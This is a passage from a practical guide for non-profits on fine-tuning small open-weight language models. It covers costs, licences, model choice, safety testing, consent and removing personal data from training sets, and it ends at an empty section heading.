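A small fine-tuned model can beat a much larger one on a narrow task. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) trained a three-billion-weight IBM model to decide when a chatbot should ask the user what a question means. For example, if the chatbot has just described two credit cards and the user asks about "this card", the chatbot should ask which one. After training on 3,509 examples, the model made the right decision 96.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the same model with only a prompt. GPT-4o scored 79.4% and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1%.

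The two commercial models made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o missed more than half of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93% of them, but also asked for clarification on more than half of the difficult questions that the conversation had already made clear. Many of those difficult questions came from another large model's mistakes about ambiguity, which probably made the test harder for prompted models. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol also asked unnecessary questions in 27.5% of ordinary clear cases.

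Fine-tuning has a similar advantage when the categories are fixed. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a fine-tuned local model beat prompted frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. On a separate set of real documents, the lead was 7.4 points. Most of the gain came from the model learning to keep to the official list. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a fine-tuned three-billion-weight model beat two frontier models on all seven datasets at identifying how people and things in a text are related. The frontier models had no examples in their prompts, so adding some would probably narrow the gap.

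A fine-tuned small model can lose its advantage on tasks it wasn't trained for. Ferrazzi and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, with 1.7 billion weights, averaged 63.9 on the tasks it had trained for, while a prompted model with 32 billion averaged 54.7. On six datasets the small model had not trained on, it scored 39.3 and the large one 61.7. The large model also did better on medical exam questions, even though the small one had trained on questions of that kind. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used models to grade other models' answers in several languages, likewise found that prompting a large model worked better than fine-tuning on material from outside the training domain.

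Essay marking falls in between. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-weight Llama's score from 0.222 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best fine-tuned version did about as well as GPT-5-mini but fell slightly short of larger commercial models. A school allowed to use those models would have little reason to fine-tune for better marking alone, but it might do so to keep pupils' essays on its own machines.

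Fine-tuning is most likely to be worthwhile when a job is narrow and stable, the organisation has hundreds or thousands of good examples, and a well-prompted model keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. A helpdesk that receives new kinds of question every month is a poor candidate. LeBeau and colleagues add that a newer general model may make the fine-tuned one unnecessary, so the fine-tuned model needs to be compared with each new general model that comes out.

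### How much computing a training run takes

A standard rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more.

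Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.6 hours on one Nvidia A100, a chip that many research centres own. Three passes through the data make 15 million tokens, so training needs 6 × 8 billion × 15 million, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁷, operations. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and the estimate assumes it runs at 40% of that speed.

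Training the same model on 10 billion tokens of text in a new language takes about 1,070 A100-hours, or six weeks on a single chip. Jacaranda's continued pretraining in Swahili used far less text, 321.5 million tokens. One pass through that text would take about 30 hours for a seven-billion-weight model.

Rental prices vary widely. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed an A100 at $0.534 an hour on 14 November 2026, but this was the cheapest offer on one marketplace and had doubled in a week. The newer H100 is about three times as fast. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts its October price at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and its median advertised price at $3.53.

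| Job | A100-hours | Cost at $0.534 an hour | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, three passes | 1.6 | $0.85 | 0.5 | $1.40 |
| 10 billion tokens of new-language text | 1,070 | $570 | 340 | $920 |

These figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast. IDinsight's model has only two billion weights, so by the same rule three passes through its 12,000 messages would have taken about half an hour on an A100 if each example had been 500 tokens long, but its runs took 36 to 48 hours. Chips often sit idle while data loads, or process padding, the filler that makes short texts the same length as long ones. Most projects also train several times with different settings. The rule also assumes full fine-tuning, which for a model this size needs more memory than one A100 has. LoRA needs less memory and about a third fewer operations. Even at 48 hours each, ten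 runs on an H100 would cost about $1,300, less than many organisations would spend on preparing the data.

### The cost of people

WestEd's training run took three to five hours and cost around a dollar. Collecting, cleaning, formatting and checking the data took about two weeks of staff time, although there were only 60 reading passages, 12 of which WestEd kept back for testing.

A larger project might have a first-year budget like the one below. The wages, $30 an hour for staff and $60 for experts, are illustrative, and organisations should replace them with their own.

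| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 10,000 examples, one minute each | $5,000 |
| Expert review of the data | 1,000 examples, three minutes each | $3,000 |
| Expert testing | Two experts, 400 answers, three minutes each | $2,400 |
| Training | Ten runs of 1.6 A100-hours | $9 |
| Hosting | One A100 all year at $0.534 an hour | $4,700 |
| Technical upkeep | One day a week | $12,500 |

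Training is by far the smallest cost. Generating examples with another model, as IDinsight did, can make labelling cheaper. But HelpMum's vaccine model, which was trained mostly on generated answers, shows why an organisation should hesitate to cut expert review. Checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests also costs money.

One expert may not be enough to rate answers, especially on safety. Fatyanosa and colleagues asked three nutrition specialists to rate the same 50 answers. Agreement between two of them was 0.78 for factual accuracy but only 0.16 for clinical safety, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The specialists also questioned between 6% and 10% of the reference answers, which nutritionists had written.

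### Hosting a model or paying by use

An organisation that hosts its own model pays for the chip whether or not anyone uses it, while a commercial service charges for each request. Ignoring other differences, the two cost the same when

$$n = \frac{H}{p}$$

where n is the number of requests a month, H is the monthly cost of hosting, and p is the service's price per request.

At $0.534 an hour, an A100 running all month costs about $390. Jev, the commercial sorting model, cost Šuppa and Kopčan a median of $0.05 per 1,000 items, so hosting a model on the A100 would break even with Jev at 7.8 million items a month. One A100 could probably handle that volume, about three items a second, but few charities receive so many messages. A helpdesk with 15,000 messages a day would pay about $23 a month for Jev. It could instead rent an A100 for an hour each night, for about $16 a month, if its messages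 could wait until then, but a service looking for medical emergencies could not accept that delay.

Written answers cost more to produce, so hosting becomes competitive at a lower volume. PROMPTS, Jacaranda's text-message service, answers about 450,000 questions a month. At $390 a month, hosting would cost a little under a tenth of a cent per answer. If it also takes a day of technical work a week, at the wages assumed above, the cost rises to about a third of a cent, and hosting is cheaper only than services that charge more than that. On an H100 at $2.74 an hour, that break-even price would be about two-thirds of a cent.

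Prompt length also affects the comparison. Services usually charge for every input token, so an organisation that includes four long examples in its prompt pays for them with every request. A fine-tuned model may not need those examples, so fine-tuning can save money when there are many requests, even if it does not improve the answers.

An organisation that must keep its records in-house has to compare the cost of hosting with the value of the work instead.

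### Where to find computing power and help

Public programmes give away computing time that would be expensive to rent. In the United States, the National Science Foundation funds ACCESS, which lets researchers and educators apply for supercomputer time. In January 2024 the foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which combines public computers with contributions from companies. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking accepts applications from universities, public bodies and companies, and its AI Factories give particular help to start-ups and small firms. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge.

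The eligibility rules and the amount of computing time applicants can request change from one call for applications to the next. A small charity can often apply more easily with a university, which may also have its own cluster that staff can use free or at cost. Adapting a model to a new language would be a modest request for any of these machines. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples needs so little computing that the staff time spent on an application could cost more than renting a chip.

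Grants, like those behind Jacaranda's Swahili model, can cover the staff and expert time that computing programmes do not.

Hosted fine-tuning services let an organisation train a model by uploading examples, without managing any chips. OpenAI is closing its self-serve option, but other companies offer to train open-weight models. Before uploading anything, the organisation should check that it is allowed to send its data to the service and that it can download the finished weights. Without the weights, it may lose the model if the service closes.

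Free tools are enough for a first trial. *How social impact organizations use open source AI* (Ekwa and Sikora, 2026) recommends Qwen3-4B, which supports 119 languages and runs on a laptop, and programs such as LM Studio and llama.cpp, which work offline. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has a free tier for trying models online, and its paid plan includes $2 of credits a month. Ekwa and Sikora's organisation, Tech To The Rescue, runs a seven-week programme in which technology companies help charities build a prototype for free. WestEd's Data Integration Support Center offers free advice to American public agencies.

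### From trying open models to using them

Many developers who try open models do not put them into service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey, carried out with the research firm SlashData, of developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 1,494 developers took part in May 2026. Of those using open models, 51% had them in production (live use), compared with 63% of those using closed models.

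Mozilla also asked about the obstacles to using open models.

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

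Developers named difficulty with fine-tuning as an obstacle, but they more often named the work of running a model afterwards. The share of professional developers with open models in production rose only from 53% at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises, while the share with closed models rose from 54% to 73%. SlashData infers that spending more money does not by itself remove these obstacles. Large companies may also prefer to buy a service that comes with support and security certificates. Half of the developers used both kinds of model, so some probably experimented with an open one and chose a closed one for the finished product.

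The survey covered developers who were already building with AI, and Mozilla campaigns for open-source software. Non-profits describe somewhat different problems. In a survey reported in *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), 34% cited lack of staff capacity or time to learn as a major barrier to using AI of any kind, 29% cited a lack of clear policies or strategy, and 27% cited cost.

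## Choosing the starting model and reading its licence

A project can quickly rule out most of the hundreds of available open-weight models by checking their size, their languages, and whether they come in the version it needs, pretrained or instruction-tuned. It can then choose among the remaining few by comparing their licences, published training data and safety behaviour.

### A size that fits the hardware

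The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits used to store each one. Most makers publish weights at 16 bits. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, can cut this to about four bits, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Maker | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
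|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 (United States) | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Alibaba (China) | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM (Europe) | 9.1 billion | 18.2 GB | 4.5 GB |
| EuroLLM-22B | EuroLLM (Europe) | 22 billion | 44 GB | 11 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta (United States) | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
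| TildeOpen 30B | Tilde (Latvia) | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |

These figures cover the weights alone. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and training takes more memory than running.

Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, chose a small model because its customers may have little graphics memory. In Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, Nextcloud engineer Marcel Klehr says he did not want to assume that they had even 16 gigabytes. The seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 fits in less than that.

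Some large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The active weights largely determine its speed, but the computer still has to hold all 816 billion in memory. Meta runs the model on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough only if each weight takes up about one byte or less. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, needs at least 64 data-centre chips, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Few charities could run either model, let alone train it.

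### Coverage of the language

A long list of supported languages does not show how well a model handles each one. *Prelude 9B*, the OpenEuroLLM consortium's announcement of its new European model of the same name, reports about 10 trillion tokens of training text in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the text. The other 34 languages share the remaining 2 trillion or so tokens, an average of nearly 60 billion each. Even a hundredth of that average is more text than Jacaranda used to add Swahili to Llama 2. But the consortium did not divide the text evenly, and it warns that the model works best in languages with plenty of text online.

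Even the number of languages depends on how the maker counts them. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* project page lists 36 languages instead of 35, and the July 2026 model card splits the 36 into 41 codes because it counts some variants separately, such as the two written forms of Norwegian.

An organisation can check a model's tokenizer in minutes by counting the tokens in a page of its own text and in an English translation of that page. If the page takes 700 tokens and the translation takes 280, the model will need two and a half times as many steps to write the page as to write the translation. OpenEuroLLM trained its own tokenizer for European languages, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A vocabulary this large uses many of a model's weights. Nearly a quarter of Prelude's weights only convert tokens to numbers and back, which leaves about 6.9 billion for everything else. A fluent speaker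 should also read some of the model's answers, because an efficient tokenizer does not guarantee good writing.

Other European models differ in the languages they cover. The EuroLLM project trained its 22-billion-parameter model on more than 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Tilde built TildeOpen for Nordic and Eastern European languages that larger developers have neglected. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% of its training data is not in English. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 mainly on English, so a project in Latvian or Acholi would probably do better with another model, even if it values Ai2's openness.

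### Pretrained or instruction-tuned

Many makers publish both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of a model. Most organisations that want a model to answer people should start with the instruction-tuned version. It can already follow requests and decline dangerous ones, so a few thousand examples may be enough to teach it a particular job. IDinsight and HelpMum both started this way. However, further training can weaken the maker's safety training, so the organisation has to check for this.

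A pretrained model makes more sense for a project that plans to add a language by training on billions of tokens of raw text. Such long training would overwrite much of what instruction tuning had taught, so the organisation would have to repeat that stage anyway. A pretrained model can also suit a sorting task, which does not require conversation. If the surrounding software accepts only "today", "this week" or "no action", the model cannot give a user dangerous instructions, though it can still put an emergency in the wrong category.

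### Starting from Prelude

Prelude currently comes only as a pretrained model. OpenEuroLLM announced it on 2 December 2026 and expects to publish an instruction-tuned version within weeks, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The consortium warns that the current model has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and that nobody should use it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures.

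An organisation that starts from Prelude gets a great deal of expensive work for free. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, pretraining would have taken about 1.2 million A100-hours, worth roughly $650,000 even at the low marketplace price of $0.534 an hour. To build a public helpdesk on the model, though, the organisation would have to supply several things itself:

- Requests paired with good answers, in every language the helpdesk will use. Jacaranda used hundreds of thousands of pairs for AfroLlama3, but a narrower assistant would need fewer.
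- A fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins, used in the same way during training and in service.
- Safety examples, including harmful requests with refusals, risky requests with careful answers, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- Filters for incoming and outgoing text, and a way to pass difficult cases to staff.
- Documents to consult. Prelude's training data ends in late 2025, and the model has no access to newer information.

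The organisation would also have to test all of this in each language. A small team that wants to use Prelude for conversation would do better to wait for the instruction-tuned version and test that first. A university that studies how models learn languages has more reason to start now, because it can download checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. One was saved just before the final phase, when the consortium gradually reduced the size of each training step. That checkpoint may be a better base for continued pretraining than the finished model, because its weights were still changing in larger steps.

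### What the licences allow

A model's licence determines whether an organisation may use the model for its purpose, change it, and pass on the changed version. These permissions differ between the main types of licence.

| Licence | Derived models | Naming and credit | Conditions for passing a model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed, and the organisation may put its own terms on its changes | No right to use the maker's trademarks | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files |
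| OpenMDW | Allowed | No special name | Include the licence and keep notices of origin |
| CC BY 4.0 | Allowed | Credit the maker | Link to the licence and state what has changed |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | Allowed | Fixed wording that credits NVIDIA | Include the agreement and the credit in a notice file |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Allowed, within Meta's use policy | Name must begin with "Llama", and the maker must display "Built with Llama" | Include the licence |

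Prelude, Olmo 3, Apertus and Muse Glimmer use Apache 2.0, a long-established software licence that many lawyers already know. It permits use for any purpose, including commercial use. The permission is irrevocable, so a maker cannot withdraw it from someone who follows the terms.

The Linux Foundation introduced the OpenMDW licence in 2025 because a model release contains much more than software. The licence covers whatever the maker includes, such as weights, code, documentation and data. By August 2026, developers had released 48 groups of models under it, 30 of them from NVIDIA (OpenMDW, 2026). The TildeOpen model uses CC BY 4.0, a licence more often used for text and images.

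Licences written by a model's developer need closer reading. NVIDIA claims no rights over the text its models generate, but anyone who redistributes a model must include a specified sentence of credit. In 2025, its licence also ended the rights of any user who weakened a model's safety guardrails without adding a comparable replacement. Fine-tuning could conceivably weaken them by accident. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires a published model's name to begin with "Llama" if the model was fine-tuned from Llama or trained on text that Llama generated. A charity could therefore call its model "Llama-Midwife" but not "Midwife-Llama". Meta's use policy also prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, so a health or legal-aid service needs to confirm that its model gives only information that staff are entitled to give.

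Meta now uses two kinds of licence. It released Muse Glimmer under an Apache licence, which Willison, a software developer, welcomed as "clean" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling the old Llama licences "janky". Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. A charity that charges for a service or works with a company should check whether it qualifies for free use.

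The licence named on a model's download page can be wrong. OpenMDW found that the page for one model from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's own files. An announcement of a new licence may not apply to existing models. NVIDIA's announcement in May 2026 that it would use the OpenMDW licence, for example, covered only future models in four families. An organisation should therefore read the licence file that comes with the exact version it downloads, and keep a dated copy with the weights. If it combines two models, as Jacaranda did with its separate language versions, it has to meet the terms of both.

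### How much the maker publishes

A permissive licence lets people use whatever the maker has published, which varies by maker and may be very little.

| What the maker publishes | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | Running, fine-tuning and testing the model |
| Weights and a detailed technical report | Judging the maker's methods, without being able to repeat them |
| Training code and a full description of the data as well | Building a similar model, given enough money |
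| The data, checkpoints and training logs as well | Searching the training text, and tracing when the model learned something |

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not always the data itself. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied this information about the data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this does not make them open-source AI.

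Mozilla's result applies only to the sixteen releases it chose. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. Ai2 has done the same for every stage of Olmo 3, which earned the model Nextcloud's highest ethical rating. That rating requires public training data and open-source training software. OpenEuroLLM has published Prelude's code, settings, logs, test results and checkpoints. It has also published the data for the main training phase, but not yet for the final phase, which it planned as the last fifth of training, or about 2 trillion tokens.

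The European Open Source AI Index grades these parts separately, which helps with models that are open in one respect and closed in another. For instance, it distinguishes the data used for pretraining from the data used to turn the pretrained model into a product. An organisation worried about safety should look at the second kind, because the model's refusals come from it.

Open training data is useful even to a small team. A school can search it for the exam questions it plans to use as a test, since a model that has already seen the answers will score too well. A language organisation can check how much of the text in its language is machine translation. This is worth checking for Prelude, whose sources include a collection called MultiSynt/MT. But a project that only needs to sort messages may gain little from open data and can reasonably choose a better model whose training data is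 private.

### Safety behaviour before any change

The organisation should test how each remaining candidate handles harmful requests before training anything. Otherwise it cannot tell later whether fine-tuning caused a problem or the model already had it.

The test needs harmful requests that the service's users might send, and harmless requests that look similar. A maternal health service, for example, could pair a question about how to hide a poisoning with one about a child who has swallowed bleach. The organisation runs both sets in every language it will use, with the same quantisation and instructions as in service, and saves the answers as well as the scores. It scores the two sets separately because a model can appear very safe by refusing everything.

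A developer's safety results are a starting point. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can download it, and reports strong safeguards in the categories it measured. These results do not show how the model behaves in Hausa, or after someone compresses it to four bits. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the one that handles harmful requests better is the safer choice, although models differ in how much of this behaviour survives fine-tuning.

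A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading for a pretrained model. Prelude may respond to a dangerous request with an unrelated paragraph because it does not hold conversations. Once an organisation trains it to answer questions, it may answer dangerous ones too.

### Where open models come from

Chinese companies make most of the heavily used open models. Mozilla looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights. Seven of those eight were built in China. The ranking reflects developers who pay for a hosted service and leaves out models that clinics or newsrooms run on their own machines. But Chinese companies also make many of the small models that such organisations use, including Alibaba's Qwen family.

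Qwen models come in many sizes and cover many languages, and Alibaba updates them often. Running one locally does not send data to China. The main objection for a newsroom or school is that Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the state's political line, which can affect how a model answers questions about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Fine-tuning on local news would not necessarily correct this, so the test should include these subjects. The risk is much smaller for a model that sorts appointment requests. Some funders and public agencies may also refuse a Chinese model, so it is sensible to ask them before training one.

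Meta stepped back from open weights after its Llama models, then returned on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) states that the model was made by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026) reports that it can run on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* notes that it accepts only about half as much text at once as Qwen3.6 27B or Google's Gemma 4.

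Glimmer gives an organisation that cannot use Chinese models a recent American alternative with few legal restrictions. But it is more than three times the size of the models that Jacaranda and HelpMum adapted, and Meta's plans could change again. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

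A company that publishes open weights can change the licence for its next version, stop making small models or stop publishing altogether, while the old model becomes steadily more out of date. Low revenue makes this more likely, and the Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's report, puts open models at 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) goes further, arguing that users of open weights are tenants of the companies that make them because, without the data, methods and training code, they have something a company "can withdraw tomorrow". This is too strong for a model that an organisation has already downloaded under Apache 2.0.

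Using a model from a public or non-profit maker reduces some of the risks of relying on large companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*, which announces EuroLLM-22B, presents such models as protection against the limited openness and uncertain availability of large companies' models. However, public and non-profit models may not perform as well. OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude's English results as broadly competitive with other fully open models of its size, a group that excludes Qwen and Gemma. Klehr, who favours Olmo, thinks more Nextcloud customers would use AI if a fully open model performed equally well. These makers also depend on grants. If OpenEuroLLM's funding ended, few could afford another pretraining run, although anyone could legally continue its work.

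An organisation can limit its dependence on any one of these makers by also testing a model from another maker. If it keeps its training examples in plain text, without the special markers that a particular model uses, it can train the second model on them when the first is no longer good enough.

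## Collecting and preparing the training data

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the answers in its dataset, whatever they contain. If staff labelled similar messages in different ways, or left a caller's phone number in an answer, the model can learn the inconsistency or the number. Most of the work of preventing this happens before training, starting with deciding what a good answer is.

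### Writing the test set first

A good way to define the task is to create the test set, the examples reserved for judging the finished model, before collecting any training data. A helpline might take 300 past messages, ask two experienced workers to label each one separately, and then discuss every disagreement. Some disagreements will be slips, but others will show that staff never settled a rule, such as whether a newborn who has missed one feed counts as urgent. The team should settle those rules now, because the model can't learn a consistent rule from contradictory examples.

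A random sample contains few urgent messages, which matter most. At Jacaranda's rate of about 7%, only 21 of the 300 messages would show signs of an emergency, so missing one would lower the detection rate by nearly five points. The helpline should add more urgent messages and report the results on them separately.

Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models for businesses, also uses evaluations to make training data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) describes building an evaluation with each of four customers. A model drafted an answer to each request, an evaluator graded the draft and explained its faults, and the model revised the draft until it passed. This makes the examples consistent, but a flaw in the evaluation can end up in all of them.

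Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, shows why an average score is not enough. Its speech recognition model for te reo Māori, the Māori language, kept losing text when a second person began to speak, so language specialists made a 60-minute test from radio news segments, each with a presenter and two interview clips. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the next model mostly fixed this fault and made fewer errors overall, but was worse at regional speech. Speakers in Te Taitokerau often pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new model sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless "haka mua".

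The specialists kept that model out of service until the team had fixed it. The team suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of newly added English recordings, in which an "h" sound is nearly always spelled "h". The team then added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. The fault went away, but it was unclear which addition had helped because the team had made both at once. A text project can take the same precaution by testing dialects, age groups or clinics separately.

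### What people agreed to

A helpline's privacy notice may cover answering people's messages but not training a model on them. Before collecting old messages, the helpline should find the notice that applied when people wrote and check whether they agreed to training, to outside companies handling their messages, and to publication of the resulting model. If the notice doesn't cover these uses, the helpline can ask people again, seek legal and ethical review, or train on artificial messages. Deleting names doesn't remove the need for these steps, because a story about a stillbirth in a small town can still identify someone.

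Someone may also withdraw consent later, so the organisation should keep a record of which examples came from whom, separately from the training text. It can then delete that person's messages from its dataset, but the only sure way to remove their effect on the model is to train it again without them. The organisation cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Researchers sometimes have permission to use personal data without consent. For *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on identifiable records from a Munich hospital after its ethics board waived consent. The waiver was for a study of whether models leak such records, and the researchers kept the data in-house and released none of the weights trained on it. A charity that plans to publish its model is in a very different position.

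Te Hiku Media collected new recordings to train its Māori speech model. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the station first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases. More than 2,500 people then signed up in ten days for its public campaign, Kōrero Māori. They read over 200,000 phrases, producing about 300 hours of speech.

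Contributors gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept close to guardianship. Under the terms for Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, Rongo, the station is the guardian of the recordings. It may use them to improve its speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and customs and help revitalise the language. The Papa Reo licence, which covers the station's language tools, extends this protection to models derived from the data. Outsiders may get access if their intentions fit the same values. The licence also covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside agencies, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

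Older recordings can come with their own conditions. A release from the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) lists the conditions on recordings that Te Hiku used: nobody could profit from access, the material had to have aired already, and any reuse beyond the agreement was forbidden. Some speech may be too personal to release even on such terms. Telkom University (2026) describes a Māori text-to-speech model that its developer, Keegan, decided not to release publicly. Keegan is discussing guardianship with the three tribes of Katipa, the woman whose voice the model uses.

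A guardianship licence has drawbacks. Someone must judge each proposed use, and outsiders cannot predict as easily as under Apache 2.0 whether a use will be allowed. Te Hiku Media calls its licence a work in progress, so a later version may differ from the one a contributor accepted. Māori specialists also don't all agree on the right terms. Taiuru proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original, and criticises earlier discussions of Māori data for ignoring traditional models of ownership. Still, a language community could adapt a model that uses Apache 2.0 and release its changes under a guardianship licence.

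### How fine-tuned models repeat personal data

A model can memorise a personal detail during training and later reveal it to a stranger. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a detail must appear before this happens. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data for four models of one to two billion weights, with each appearing between one and 50 times. After training, they gave the model the text that had come just before each detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

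The models almost never revealed details that appeared only once in the fine-tuning data. When details were repeated ten times, Llama 3.2 revealed 64% of them and Gemma 2 revealed 88%, while the newer Gemma 3 revealed almost none. At 50 repetitions, Gemma 3 revealed 62%. VaultGemma still revealed 46%, even though Google had pretrained it with a mathematical privacy guarantee, because that guarantee covers only the pretraining data.

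The finding is a strong reason to remove duplicate messages. The organisation also has to search for details repeated across different messages, because a regular caller's phone number may appear in 50 of them.

Repetition may matter less when a private detail appears only in the input. Noor and colleagues trained their models to give the detail as the answer. Szep and colleagues studied names that appeared only in the input, using 26,306 German hospital discharge reports, and found that repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced a name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when each training step was about ten times larger.

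Their tests also show how hard it is to tell whether a model has memorized a name or guessed it. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, a small Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. But it produced only 15 different names both before and after, and some of them would have been common enough to guess. Fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count in models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

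A fine-tuned model can reveal personal details from its training data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) put invented personal details into small sets of medical and legal conversations and tried to recover them from models trained on those conversations. The attack could be much more successful if the attacker knew even a little context, such as a person's symptoms. The attack requires the probability the model assigns to each token. A company's service can hide these probabilities, but anyone who downloads the weights can calculate them, so an organisation that plans to publish its model has to clean the data more thoroughly.

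### Removing personal data

Software can find most obvious identifiers. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released under Apache 2.0, is small enough to run on a laptop, so the original messages can stay on site. It marks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 96% on a standard benchmark. The score averages the share of details the filter finds and the share of its marks that are correct.

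The filter does less well on the text that many public-interest projects hold. In Hausa it found 80% of the personal details. It also found about 80% in a collection of medical and legal questions, but more than half of what it marked was wrong under that collection's rules, which count only details about the person asking. After training on a tenth of the collection, the filter scored 96% there as well. An organisation can label a few hundred of its own messages and train the filter on them.

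According to its model card, the filter is "not an anonymization or compliance guarantee", so staff still have to read a sample of the cleaned text and look for combinations of details that identify someone, such as a rare illness and the name of a village. They can replace a real name with an invented one of the same kind instead of a blank, so that the training messages still resemble live ones.

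Changing the training method can also reduce leaks. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. With it, Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted details in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 repetitions. But accuracy fell substantially on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%. Llama 3.2 scored 79% after ordinary training and 47% after private training, while Gemma 2 fell from 87% to 74%.

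Another remedy is to train the model, after fine-tuning, to prefer text with the names masked. In one comparison by Szep and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model completed 3 names after this training, down from 48. The results varied with model size, and in repeated runs of three remedies on the smallest model, even the best removed only about 40% of the direct memorisation. Neither method is a good substitute for removing the details before fine-tuning.

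### Personal data and lost refusals

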